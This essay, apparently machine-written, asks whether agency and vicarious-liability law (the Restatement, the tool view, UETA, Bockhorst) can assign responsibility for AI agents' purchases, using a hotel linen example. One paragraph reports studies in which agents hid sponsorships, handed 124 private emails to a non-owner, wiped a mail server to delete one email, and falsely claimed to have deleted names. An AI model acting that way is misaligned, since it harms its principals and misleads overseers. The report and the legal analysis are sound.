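# Can existing agency and vicarious liability law handle what AI agents do?

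## How the law holds one party responsible for another's acts

Agency law governs when one person can act for another and change the other's legal position, for example by signing a contract that the other must honor. The related rules of vicarious liability make one person pay for harm that someone else wrongfully caused. The usual example is an employer who pays for an employee's careless driving. Judges developed both sets of rules over several centuries with human clerks, brokers, servants and drivers in mind. Companies now give some of the same work to software that acts without a person checking each step, and courts have barely begun to decide who is responsible for the result.

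The question has become practical because companies have started to let software spend their money. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, reported that Amazon's online store for business software now lets corporate customers authorize AI agents to buy products without human approval. The customer sets the agent's budget and decides which purchases a person must still approve. Matt Yanchyshyn, the Amazon vice president in charge of the store, told Shao that customers could let agents buy in some categories "100% independently", and that setting the guardrails is the buyer's job. An executive at Vanta, a company that automates compliance work, expects a human to stay involved in deals of seven figures or more. For smaller deals, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), in the payments trade press, describes Walmart, Maersk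 and Vodafone already using AI negotiators to strike binding deals with more suppliers than a human team could handle.

In a note to clients, the law firm Baker McKenzie described the shift from chatbots to AI agents as a move from content into conduct. Disputes about chatbots have mostly concerned what goes into them and what comes out. An AI agent can log in to systems, issue refunds and commit its user to a purchase, which brings in contract, tort and agency law. Few American statutes or court decisions mention AI agents, so judges will mostly have to start from rules about people. The firm expects them to look to the humans and companies behind the software. That is probably right, but it doesn't settle which company would be liable, for which acts, and on what legal ground.

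### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that acts toward a goal with little or no human review. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines it similarly, as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals.

Two older kinds of software resemble AI agents but raise fewer problems. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI in small and medium-sized companies, distinguishes agents from chatbots, which answer questions in a conversation, and from robotic process automation, which runs steps that someone fixed in advance. If a chatbot is asked which towel supplier is cheapest, a person reads its answer and decides whether to buy. A script that reorders 200 towels whenever stock falls below 100 does the buying itself, but a person chose the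 product, quantity and supplier when writing it. An AI agent told to keep the linen closet full may compare suppliers, pick one, fill in the order form and pay, without any person choosing that purchase beforehand or at the time.

Some products are hard to classify. ChatGPT Agent, one of the systems in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), runs inside an ordinary chat window, but it operates a browser on a virtual computer and deals with websites on the user's behalf. The legal analysis depends on what a product does, whatever it looks like on screen.

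### Principal, legal agent and third party

Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly than programmers do. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person, the principal, shows a wish that another person act on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control", and the other person agrees. DeMott and Tan (2025), in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, warn that this definition does not necessarily cover everything that businesses call an agent. It is doubtful whether it covers software, since it mentions only persons. In what follows, "legal agent" means a person who meets the definition, and "AI agent" means the software.

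Suppose a hotel employs a purchasing manager who orders sheets from a textile mill. The hotel is the principal, the manager is its legal agent and the mill is the third party. The order ordinarily creates a contract between the hotel and the mill. The manager personally owes the mill nothing and has no claim to the sheets. Such arrangements are so common that people rarely notice them. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law* (2011), gives the example of a shopper who hands money to a stranger in a store and walks out with the goods without wondering whether a sale has taken place.

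DeMott and Tan divide the consequences of agency into inward and outward ones. The inward consequences are the manager's duties to the hotel. She owes it loyalty, so she may not take secret commissions from the mill, run a side business that competes with the hotel, or use its confidential information. She must also follow lawful instructions and stay within her authority. The outward consequences are that her acts and knowledge change the hotel's position toward the mill. If the mill warns her that a batch of sheets is defective, a court will generally treat the hotel as having received the warning, even if she told nobody. These effects apply whether or not the hotel and the manager agreed to them.

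### Contracts and torts

When an agent's acts affect third parties, courts decide separately whether a contract binds the principal and who pays for a tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award damages.

Whether a contract binds the principal depends on the agent's authority. A legal agent has actual authority to do what the principal told her to do and whatever that task reasonably requires. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) gives the example of a driver taking a package across the country, who may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf. An agent has apparent authority to do what the principal led the third party to reasonably believe she could do. A principal can also ratify an unauthorized deal, which means accepting it afterwards.

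Authority matters much less to tort liability. Under respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment. The Restatement counts a legal agent as an employee only if the principal controls, or has the right to control, how she does the work. Many legal agents don't meet this test. An independent broker, for example, may have full power to commit the hotel to a contract, but the hotel is ordinarily not liable if he carelessly runs over a pedestrian on the way to the signing. The hotel is liable if a laundry worker carelessly scalds a guest while doing her job, even if she has no authority to buy anything on its behalf.

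The two questions sometimes overlap. If a principal gives someone apparent authority and that person uses it to commit fraud, the principal is liable for the fraud. For example, a seller who tells customers that a friend will help with a bicycle sale is liable for the friend's lies about the bicycle.

### Direct and vicarious liability

An employer can be liable for an accident on two grounds, and claimants often have reason to try both. One is direct liability, which is liability for one's own wrong. Open Casebook gives the example of a pizza shop that hires a delivery driver knowing that he likes to drive blindfolded. The shop is liable for any car he hits because hiring him was careless. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes the two usual forms of this claim as negligent hiring, where the principal failed to check the agent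 properly, and negligent supervision, where it failed to monitor or control the agent afterwards.

An employer can be vicariously liable without having done anything wrong. Suppose a bakery hires a driver with a spotless record, trains him well and maintains its trucks. If he looks away for a moment on his rounds and hits a child, the bakery still pays. The sums can be large. A truck belonging to Larraburu Brothers, a San Francisco bakery, struck and severely injured a child, and the suit on the child's behalf sought $3 million. The bakery had $250,000 in primary insurance, according to OpenJurist's *Larraburu Brothers Inc v. Royal Indemnity Company*, the opinion in its later case against the insurer.

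Vicarious liability is attractive to claimants because they don't have to prove that the employer did anything wrong, but they must still show that the employee committed a tort. If a bakery's driver was careful and hit a child who ran out from behind a parked van, the bakery is not vicariously liable. A court can decide whether a human driver was careful by examining his conduct, but it is much less clear what the court would examine if software had acted instead.

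### Restatements and how the common law changes

Most of these rules are common law, made by judges case by case and mostly left alone by legislatures. In the United States, each state has its own body of decisions. The American Law Institute, a private organization of legal professionals, tries to bring order to them by publishing Restatements, which set out the rules of a field much as a statute would. It published the first Restatement of Agency in 1933 and the third in 2006. *Relying on Restatements* (Balganesh, 2022) notes that law students learn early to treat Restatements as "highly persuasive" even though they do not bind courts. Some courts give them more weight than that. The American Law Institute reports a federal case about an unauthorized advertising text message in which the court applied the Third Restatement as the federal common law of agency.

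The drafters of a Restatement also do more than count how many states follow each rule. Richard Revesz, then the institute's director, explained on its blog, The ALI Adviser, that they look for the majority rule, then for trends, then for the rule that fits best with the rest of the law, and finally for the one that works best. If 30 states have adopted one rule but the 20 that considered the point most recently chose another, the drafters may adopt the minority rule, provided they say so and give reasons.

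Courts change the law in small steps. A judge who meets new facts decides whether an old rule covers them, and later judges follow, extend or narrow that decision. The High Court of Australia has described how Chief Justice Holt, in England around 1700, extended masters' liability for their servants as shipping and commerce grew, giving varying reasons for doing so. English judges were still extending the rule three centuries later. *The Catholic Child Welfare Society & Ors v Various claimants & Ors* (Fairclough, 2012) summarizes a decision that held a Catholic teaching order vicariously liable for abuse by its brothers in a school. The brothers were not the order's employees, but the court found the relationship close enough to employment. In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses (Appellant) v BXB (Respondent)* (2023), however, the UK Supreme Court refused to hold a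 religious organization liable for a rape by one of its elders, and remarked on how far the boundaries had already moved this century.

A court could extend these rules to software in the same way, by deciding that an AI agent is similar enough to a clerk or an employee, or it could equally decide that the resemblance is superficial. The wording of the old rules will rarely settle the question, so the answer depends a good deal on why the rules exist.

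### Why principals and employers pay

Judges and scholars have offered several reasons, and they have never agreed on one.

Control is the most familiar reason for holding an employer liable. An employer can tell an employee how to do the work, so it seems fair that the employer should answer for how it is done. In the Catholic teaching order case, Lord Phillips listed control among five reasons for employer liability, but only control "to a greater or lesser degree". An English appeal court had held that year that control was important but not decisive. American law relies on control more heavily, because the Restatement defines an employee partly by the employer's right to control how the employee works.

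The employer's benefit may be the better justification. An employer gains from the activity and should therefore bear its costs, as a post on the University of Oxford (2023) law faculty's blog explains. Dalley bases a theory of agency on this idea and applies it to contracts as well as torts. She calls agency "a technology" because it lets a person do more than she could alone, and the law then assigns her the consequences as if she had acted herself. The principal is responsible because she decided to use an agent at all, whichever agent she picks. Dalley considers the objection that hiring someone is too remote a cause of what that person later does, more a background condition than an act. She answers that it is an abnormal background condition, because the principal has put someone else in her own place. Dalley limits the principal's responsibility to consequences that a reasonable person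 could have foreseen, which may be an awkward standard for software whose behavior surprises the people who built it.

The bluntest reason for vicarious liability is the defendant's ability to pay. Lord Phillips wrote that the purpose of vicarious liability is to place the loss, where that is fair, on a defendant with the means to compensate the victim. In 2023 the same court cautioned that a defendant's greater wealth does not justify extending liability beyond its principled boundaries. An employer's wealth therefore helps explain the rule but cannot by itself extend it to a new kind of wrongdoer.

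Reliance matters most for contracts. Dalley argues that without agency law, third parties would refuse to deal with anyone who could not prove he was the principal himself, and principals could not be sure of getting what their agents had bargained for. The mill ships the sheets because it trusts the hotel to honor the order.

Courts also hope to prevent harm. An employer who pays for accidents has a motive to choose and supervise people carefully. According to the Shouse Law Group, a law firm, California judges cite prevention alongside compensating victims and placing losses on those who benefit. Brown (2021), in *Developing a Contextual Pluralist Model of Vicarious Liability*, accepts the common criticism that no single theory accounts for the whole doctrine. This has caused few problems with human employees, since the reasons mostly support the same result. The UK Supreme Court thinks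 that judges can apply the usual tests in the vast majority of cases without considering policy, and need it only as a final check in difficult cases, which are likely to include those about AI agents.

### A hotel that buys its linen through an AI agent

Suppose the hotel now gives the purchasing manager's job of ordering linen to an AI agent. The agent watches stock levels, compares suppliers and places orders in the hotel's name, with a limit of $5,000 per order. Nobody at the hotel reviews an order before it goes out. A vendor sells the agent to the hotel as a finished product, but a separate company, the developer, built the language model it runs on. Gabison and Xian found that most companies selling agents get their models from outside providers, as this vendor does.

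The hotel is the deployer, because it puts the agent to work. The head of housekeeping, who types in what the hotel needs, is the user. The suppliers and anyone else the agent's actions might harm are third parties. Each company controls something different. The hotel chose the task and the spending limit, the vendor decided what the agent can do and how it connects to suppliers, and the developer trained the model that chooses among suppliers.

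Usually the agent orders $3,000 worth of sheets, the supplier delivers them and the hotel pays, so the question of legal responsibility doesn't arise. But if the agent orders $50,000 worth, or promises a supplier something the hotel never offered, someone has to bear a loss that no human decided to risk.

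## Whether software can be an agent in law

The hotel's linen software does the purchasing manager's old job, which raises the question of whether it is also the hotel's legal agent. If it is, a court could apply the existing rules on authority and employer liability to it largely unchanged. Otherwise, the court needs another way to connect the software's orders to the hotel.

### The definition, applied to the hotel

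Under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement, agency requires the principal's assent, the agent's consent, action on the principal's behalf and the principal's control. The section also defines the relationship as "fiduciary", so the agent must put the principal's interests first.

The hotel clearly showed its assent by giving the AI agent an ordering account, a task and a $5,000 limit, which a newly hired manager would take as permission to buy. The only difficulty is that the definition requires assent to another person.

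The agent's consent is harder to establish than the principal's. An AI agent may answer an instruction with "I'll take care of it" and start work, and either would show consent if a human did it. But a human who consents also takes on duties to the principal, which she was free to refuse. The software's reply creates no duties, because nobody could enforce them against it. Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, answer this objection by pointing out that slaves in Rome could make contracts for their masters, although Roman law did not count them as persons. They add that Anglo-American law requires no contract between principal and agent, only the principal's willingness to let the agent bind him. The Roman example shows that a legal system can let a non-person bind someone else. It is weaker evidence that software consents, since a slave understood the task as well as any free person and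 lacked only legal personhood.

The requirement that an agent act on the principal's behalf is easier to meet, because the software uses the hotel's money to buy linen for the hotel. But benefit to the hotel would not be enough if the hotel did not control the software. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* illustrates this with *Batzel v. Smith*, in which a website operator posted an email accusing a woman of owning looted paintings. A commercial sponsor had given the operator $8,000 and presumably hoped to gain from it, but the judges all agreed that the sponsor was not vicariously liable for him because it had no right to control what he published.

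The hotel has obvious control over the software, since it can rewrite its instructions, lower the spending limit or switch it off. Cheong, Hua and colleagues object in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that control over an AI agent is spread across the model's weights, developers' hidden instructions, tools and safety filters, none of which the user can see or change. This objection probably does not prevent the software from meeting the control requirement. The sponsor in *Batzel* escaped liability because it had no right to direct the operator's activities, and the hotel plainly has a right to direct its software's activities. Principals have never needed access to an agent's thinking, just as the hotel could not inspect the purchasing manager's private opinions or undo her education.

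An AI agent comes close to meeting the legal requirements that the principal assent to the arrangement and that the agent act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. It does not meet the requirement that the agent consent, unless starting the work counts as consent.

### Why an agent must be a person

The Restatement also answers the question directly. Section 1.04 defines a person as an individual, a governmental entity, or an organization or other entity with legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. The section's official comment e requires a principal or agent to be a person, meaning someone who can be "the holder of legal rights and the object of legal duties". As quoted in Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, the comment describes a computer program as "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". It classes programs, "at present", as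 "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

An instrumentality can have legal effects without being an agent. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) repeats the commentary's example of a man who trains his dog to fetch beer from the neighborhood store and settles the bill later. If the dog goes on its own, the man owes for the beer because he has bought it himself by means of the dog, which is not his agent.

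This does not depend on how competent the dog or the program is. Under section 3.05 of the Restatement, any person may ordinarily act so as to affect someone else's legal relations. A child who could not bind herself to a contract can therefore bind an adult principal to the same one, provided she has the minimum physical and mental ability for the task. Similarly, for a long time at common law, married women could contract for others but not for themselves. Seng and Tan point to a comment on section 3.05 about a child whose parent lets her shop online. The child can commit the parent to a purchase, but the computer she uses is not the parent's agent, "because it is not a person".

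The law allows a ten-year-old to be an agent but not software, even though a purchasing AI agent may well understand supply contracts better than the child does. The obstacle is therefore the software's lack of legal status, which better models will not change. Chopra and White concede that one competence rule would need adapting, since an agent must be of sound mind and understand the nature of the act. They would judge software's competence by its performance. If a seller's software emails the buyer the right details and updates the right database, they see no reason to demand more of it than of the telephone clerk it replaced.

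Legislatures could make software a legal person, as they did with corporations. A handbook chapter, *AI as Agents* (2022), notes that an AI agent cannot be sued and has no assets, so applying agency law seems to require granting it legal personality. In 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution that contemplated a specific legal status for autonomous robots, with registration and compulsory insurance. Powell, then a law student at Duke, argued that American agency law should recognize autonomous systems as persons outright. His fallback relies on law professor Shawn Bayern's suggestion that flexible state laws on limited liability companies might let someone set up a company with no human members and leave software in control of it. The company would be a legal person and could be an agent, though a legislature could prevent this by amending its statute.

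Making software a legal person would create other difficulties. A human agent who exceeds her authority can be liable to the third party, because by acting she implicitly promises that she has it. Seng and Tan ask who would answer for that promise if the agent were software. If the hotel did, it would be both principal and agent. If the developer did, software companies would become their customers' agents without having agreed to it. Chopra and White reply that third parties rarely rely on this remedy, so they would lose little without it. That is a fair reply about the remedy, but it also removes one of the few practical reasons for making software a person.

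### The tool view

Most lawyers who have considered the question follow the Restatement and treat the program as a tool of whoever uses it. DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, compared an "electronic agent" to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. She wrote that if a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, agency law treats the user the same as if any other equipment had malfunctioned. She rejected the comparison with an employee on a "frolic", a detour for the employee's own purposes that frees the employer from vicarious liability.

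Seng and Tan, who give the fullest defense of this view, argue that nobody needs agency law to connect a program's acts to its user, because the user performs those acts through the program. American statutes on electronic transactions are based on the same assumption. Courts can also hold companies liable without deciding the legal status of their software, as a Canadian tribunal did when Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong advice.

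The two scholars also deny that software is autonomous in any sense that matters. They argue that people set the measure of success it pursues, however oddly it behaves. The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course 37 seconds after launch and was lost at a cost of about $370 million. The cause was unclear until an inquiry traced it to a simple software error. When the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, commentators thought it was a mistake, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. Both examples support the point that what people build can behave in surprising ways. They help less in deciding who should pay when a developer, a vendor and a hotel have each set some of the parameters.

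The part of this defense that rests on software's limited abilities is out of date. In 2021 Seng and Tan could still say that no existing program was able to solve a wide variety of tasks, including new ones. Cheong and colleagues describe current AI agents as taking an open-ended goal, choosing the steps and revising the plan when something goes wrong. The argument from legal status is unaffected by this change, since Seng and Tan say that even a conscious machine could not be an agent until the law recognized it as a person.

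### The case for treating programs as agents

Chopra and White began by criticizing the tool view for attributing every act of the software to its operator, whether or not anyone intended or predicted it. That is stricter than the rule for human agents. If a hotel's purchasing manager orders goods without authority, and the supplier had no good reason to think she had it, the hotel can refuse them. If a tool places the order, the hotel appears to be bound by it. They thought this would become harder to defend as software grew more autonomous, because an operator could bear losses from erratic behavior when that was neither fair nor efficient.

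One proposal is to take the word "agent" literally. A program would have authority over only the contracts it had both permission and the means to conclude, and its operator could disclaim the rest. The program would not need to be a legal person. The abstract of its proponents' article on contracts calls "a limited form of legal agency" the most satisfying solution on both legal and economic grounds (quoted in Blackman 2012, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*).

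Chopra and White also argued that the tool view had misled American courts. One of their examples was *Marsh v. American Locker Co.*, about a parcel that went missing from a coin-operated locker. On their reading, the court refused to treat the locker company as the parcel's keeper because a locker can't consent to keep anything. Another was *Bernstein v. Northwestern National Bank*, where the court held that a bank did not become a customer's debtor when he dropped a bag into its night depository. Seng and Tan reread both decisions and found that *Marsh* depended on whether the company had exclusive control of what was in the locker. In *Bernstein*, the court did hold the bank responsible as keeper of the bag, and treated the deposit as an offer that the bank had yet to accept. Pennsylvania's highest court later held that a night deposit could create a debt. The *Bernstein* court did remark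 that an "inanimate depository" could not consciously receive anything, which gives Chopra and White's reading some basis, but neither case shows that a company escapes its obligations by using a machine.

Their better argument is that agency law allocates losses differently for different kinds of error. On eBay, for example, a buyer can set a maximum price and let the site's software bid for her. The buyer may type the wrong maximum (which they call a specification error), the software may enter a contract that she did not authorize (an induction error), or it may break down and ignore the maximum (a malfunction error). They say the tool view puts the primary loss on the buyer in all three cases. Under agency law, the buyer would bear the loss from her own typing mistake, but whoever first bore the loss from an unauthorized contract or a breakdown could recover it from eBay, which has the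 most control over the software.

Seng and Tan answer that this account omits most of the software. The seller has a program that runs the auction, the buyer has one that bids, and eBay has a third that settles the sale. Each is the tool of the party that uses it, but eBay built and operates all three, so it bears the risk of a malfunction without any need for agency law. This analysis works reasonably well for eBay but would be harder to apply to the hotel, whose AI agent comes from a vendor and runs on a developer's model. A court applying the tool view would look for the person using the tool, and the hotel, the vendor and the developer could each fit that description in different ways.

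### Objections and positions in between

Anthony Bellia, an American contracts scholar, objected that an agency relationship with a program would be unrecognizable as agency. His objection is strongest for the hotel's relationship with its software, which has little of what the law requires of a human agent: there is no consent, no loyalty and no one to sue for disloyalty. The objection is weaker for the hotel's relationship with its suppliers. To know whether an order is valid, a supplier needs to know what the hotel permitted and what it led others to believe, and both are facts about the hotel.

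In *False agency in artificial intelligence*, Bayern (2025) argues that it isn't useful to think of today's language models and chatbots as agents, and that they pose little challenge to the traditional concepts of agency. If he is right, calling them agents complicates the law with no benefit. His argument is more convincing for a chatbot that answers questions than for software that makes purchases, such as $3,000 worth of sheets.

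Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argues that the agency analogy fails where autonomy is greatest. Agency law assumes that the principal asked for roughly what the agent did. The more freely a program chooses its own methods, the less its acts can be checked against the principal's instructions, and those are the cases for which people most want a rule.

Some writers conclude that the right category depends on the software. Scholz (2018), writing about contracts formed by algorithms, would treat an algorithm as a tool or an artificial agent depending on how predictable and complex its task is. Chopra and White expected the tool doctrine to last for some time "on grounds of convenience and justice", but thought that as programs became more sophisticated, courts might turn to an analysis like the Roman one and eventually to personhood. The words "at present" in the Restatement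 allow for such changes. Powell thinks this flexibility is already needed, because the drafters had in mind automated programs that follow fixed rules in predictable settings, and newer systems adapt to events that nobody anticipated.

A sliding scale, on which software stops being a tool once it is unpredictable enough, would give a company that deploys erratic software a defense that a company with reliable software lacks. Suppliers would also have to guess, before shipping, how sophisticated the buyer's software was. A fixed category is cruder, but it lets both sides know in advance how the law will treat the software.

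Others borrow from agency law without settling the software's status. Kolt (2026) uses it alongside the economic theory of principals and agents to identify problems such as divided loyalty. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, advise against applying it directly to software. They treat its rules as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, for example through the interfaces that determine what a website will let a program do. This is sensible advice for vendors, but judges need a rule for cases in which the engineering failed. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, come closer to providing one. They separate what an AI system is from who is responsible for it, and argue that attribution through agency law serves the practical purpose of personhood without granting any status. A court could then apply the rules on authority by analogy, while accepting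 that the software does not satisfy section 1.01.

### "Not ready to be Agents"

Cheong and colleagues dispute the analogy between AI agents and legal agents. They argue, for three reasons, that AI agents cannot fill the legal role, which they write as "Agent" with a capital letter.

They begin with the number of parties. Agency law works with pairs, one principal and one agent, but a model's trainer, its host, the application's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, uses two examples to show how the roles can change. If someone asks an airline's AI agent to book a cheap flight, the agent belongs to the airline and the traveler is the third party. If a novice author hires a hypothetical literary agency that uses AI to pitch books, the agency is the author's agent and the software is just a tool it uses. Calling the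 software a subagent, meaning an agent appointed by another agent, does not solve the problem. A subagent must be answerable to the author and put the author's interests ahead of the agency's, but software has no assets to pay damages with and ranks its developer's instructions above the user's.

This makes it hard to say who the principal is, but human agency often involves several parties too. The Restatement has rules for subagents and for several principals who share one agent, and Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that courts split such arrangements into pairs. A court could do the same here and start with the pair that the dispute concerns. For example, a mill with an unpaid invoice has dealt with the hotel, regardless of who trained the model.

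Their second reason is that AI agents cannot fulfill an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They cite a test of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues, in which most models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. They also cite Shapira and colleagues, who recorded one AI agent that handed over 124 emails containing private data after someone other than its owner called the request urgent, and another that reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. A third told a researcher that it had deleted some names, although they remained in the session it was working from. AI agents also can't predict well how much computing they will use. The amount one model used on the same coding task varied by a factor of up to 30 between runs.

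These failures are good reasons to be careful about what an AI agent may do, but they don't show that agency law cannot apply. Human agents who take bribes, conceal mistakes or ignore instructions are still agents, which is why the law can call their conduct a breach. A disloyal purchasing manager can still bind the hotel to a contract for sheets. A more serious obstacle is the requirement that an agent be a person, since software cannot owe a duty however well it behaves.

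Cheong and colleagues' last reason is accountability. An AI agent has no money, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability cannot deter it. Harmful acts are also difficult to trace to one company among many, and the tests for employer liability depend on human matters such as personal motives. The point about deterrence defeats any scheme that relies on suing the software. It is a much weaker objection to rules that make the principal pay, because those rules give the principal a motive to choose and supervise the agent carefully, whether or not the agent itself can be deterred. Cheong and colleagues accept this when they say employer liability rests on a sound idea, that the party best placed to manage a risk should bear it. Their objection to the tests is more serious, because a court cannot ask whether software was pursuing its own purposes as it would with a human driver.

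Only the second of the three reasons rules out agency in the strict sense, and it rests on a ground the Restatement had already stated. The other two make the analogy harder to use.

### What turns on the choice

Suppose the hotel's AI agent behaves erratically and orders $50,000 worth of sheets. Chopra and White compared who would bear such a loss under each approach. Their comparison applies to the hotel as follows.

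| Status of the AI agent | Does the order bind the hotel? | Who else might pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Yes, unless the court adds a requirement of reasonableness | The designer, if the hotel has a claim under their contract or product liability law |
| Agent, but not a person | Only if the order was within actual or apparent authority | The designer, if the supplier has a product liability claim |
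| Agent and person | Only if the order was within actual or apparent authority | The AI agent itself, which might then sue its designer |

The great advantage of the tool view is that someone is always responsible for the order. The hotel can't escape it by telling the mill that the software acted on its own. But the view sets no limit on acts that nobody authorized or expected. If the AI agent orders 50,000 bathrobes, or agrees to sell the hotel's vans, the hotel is bound just as it is by the weekly towel order. Any limit has to come from elsewhere, such as a contract law rule that the hotel isn't bound if the other party could not reasonably have believed it would agree. Agency law has a built-in limit, because an agent's authority covers only some acts.

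For torts, the tool view is more lenient than the agency approach. If a laundry worker carelessly scalds a guest, the hotel is liable however well it trained her. If an AI agent running the boilers scalds a guest, Seng and Tan would ask whether the hotel took reasonable care in selecting, testing, operating and monitoring it. A careful hotel would not be liable, and the guest would have to try the vendor or the developer. Seng and Tan reply correctly that the guest would have to prove fault on either approach, but the fault is different. On the agency approach, the guest must show that the software's conduct fell short of a standard that no court has settled. On the tool view, the guest must show that the hotel's own conduct fell short, which is a familiar question, but a well-run hotel will often win.

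## Contracts made by software with no human review

Whatever the legal status of the hotel's linen software, its orders matter only if they can form contracts. A contract ordinarily needs an offer and an acceptance, and each must express an intention to be bound. When the software orders towels and the mill's software accepts, nobody at either company knows about or intends that particular sale. An American court faced an early version of this problem more than fifty years ago, and legislatures have since dealt with much of it by statute.

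### An insurer and its computer

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated. Bockhorst had let his car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a check for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent, then told the agent about the accident. The agent picked up the check at about 1 p.m. and sent it to the regional office without mentioning the accident or the time of payment. Without that information, the office computer issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, before the accident.

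State Farm argued that a computer process had unavoidably produced the notice and that it had never deliberately given up its right to refuse coverage. The court rejected this argument, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault."

The decision is narrower than that line suggests. It rests on waiver, the rule that a party who knows the facts and intentionally gives up a right cannot reclaim it. State Farm's adjuster and claims superintendent knew about the accident by October 6, several days before the notice went out, but the company didn't tell Bockhorst that he lacked coverage until November 18. State Farm also conceded that the payment would never have gone into the computer if the local agent had passed on what he knew. The court could therefore trace the computer's output to mistakes by identifiable employees.

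The *Bockhorst* court also assumed that a computer acts only on the information and directions its programmers give it. That poorly describes a language model that picks a supplier for reasons nobody gave it. If the hotel's staff made no error and knew nothing about an order, *Bockhorst* helps the supplier less.

### Where the intention comes from

Contract law has long applied to contracts made through machines. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, gives several examples. A parking machine only communicates terms that its owner has set. Airline software may set a fare that nobody at the airline has seen, but the airline arguably intends the fare because it programmed the formula. In automated share trading, programs on both sides agree on prices that neither owner knows at the time. In all these cases, someone decided beforehand how the program would respond. This reasoning is harder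 to apply to an AI agent that chooses terms by its own judgment. Scholz argues that a company's vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intention to support a contractual promise.

The hotel's instruction to keep the linen closet full is vague, but a human purchasing manager might work under the same instruction, and nobody would doubt that her order for 400 towels at $10 each was definite enough. Courts mostly judge intention by outward words and conduct, and the mill sees an order in the hotel's name with an exact quantity and price. Scholz's objection is therefore serious only if a court looks for the hotel's intention in its instructions alone. A court that looks at the order itself avoids the problem, but it needs a reason to treat the order as the hotel's own words.

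Scholz would find that reason in agency law. She calls algorithms "constructive agents". Like the programs in Chopra and White's proposal, they could bind a company without being legal persons. According to Gilbert + Tobin, a Canadian commentator named Mortimer also favors a status limited to forming contracts. Mortimer worries that full legal personality would let corporations use AI systems as scapegoats.

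Another scholar, Oliver, thinks agency law is unnecessary here. In Oliver's view, a company that sets up an AI program to make contracts has, by its conduct, made an open offer on whatever terms the program proposes. A court then doesn't have to decide what the program believed or intended, which Oliver expects would be difficult, unpredictable and expensive. But "whatever terms" is too broad, since a hotel that installs software to buy linen is hardly offering to buy whatever the software picks at any price. A court would have to read limits into the offer, and these would probably be much like the limits on an agent's authority.

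### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

American statutes settle part of this debate. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999), which drafts model statutes for the states, wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) to remove legal barriers to electronic records and signatures. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The commissioners stressed that UETA does not change the substantive rules of contract. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer their agreement from the circumstances.

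**Definition.** Under section 2, an electronic agent is software, or any other automated means, that someone uses to start an action or answer an electronic message "without review or action by an individual". The hotel's AI agent clearly meets this definition. In their official comment, the commissioners treated such software as a tool, so the term doesn't make it a legal agent. They reasoned that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, since the tool has no will of its own.

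**Formation.** Under the main rule, in Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one, as when a guest books a room through a hotel's website. Minnesota enacted this rule almost word for word in 2000, and it is now *Minnesota Statutes Sec. 325L.14* (2025). The commissioners explained that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The hotel's intention therefore dates from when it set up the software, and it concerns linen purchases in general. This resembles Oliver's open offer, and it also leaves unclear how far the intention extends.

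**Attribution.** Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". That wording alone gives a court little guidance, but the commissioners explained in the official comment that a person's acts include those of their human and electronic agents. An order is therefore attributed to the person behind the machine, not to the machine itself. One example in the comment is a computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain inventory information. A supplier can prove attribution in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. Such proof could matter if the hotel claimed that a hacker had placed the order.

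In their introduction to UETA, the commissioners wrote that the actions of machines will bind the user, and also that law outside the Act governs attribution. These statements seem to conflict, but both can be true if the outside law already treats a machine's output as its user's act, as the commissioners believed. If a court doubted that an AI agent was merely a tool, however, section 9 would give the court no independent test for attribution.

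Section 10 covers errors in records sent between the parties. If they agreed on a security procedure for catching errors and only one of them used it, that party can avoid the effect of an erroneous record that the other would have caught by using the procedure. A separate rule protects people who make mistakes when dealing with software. If a guest accidentally books 11 rooms instead of one, and the hotel's booking software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel, provided she notifies the hotel promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning anything she received, and has not benefited from the booking. The hotel cannot remove this right by contract.

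Under UETA, a business whose AI agent makes a mistaken purchase has fewer ways out of the contract than a person who clicks the wrong button. The commissioners called the software's own mistakes "system errors" and left them to any security procedure the parties had agreed on or, failing that, to the general law of mistake. The law of mistake was also at issue in *Quoine v. B2C2*, a Singapore dispute over mispriced cryptocurrency trades.

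### Programs that act "autonomously"

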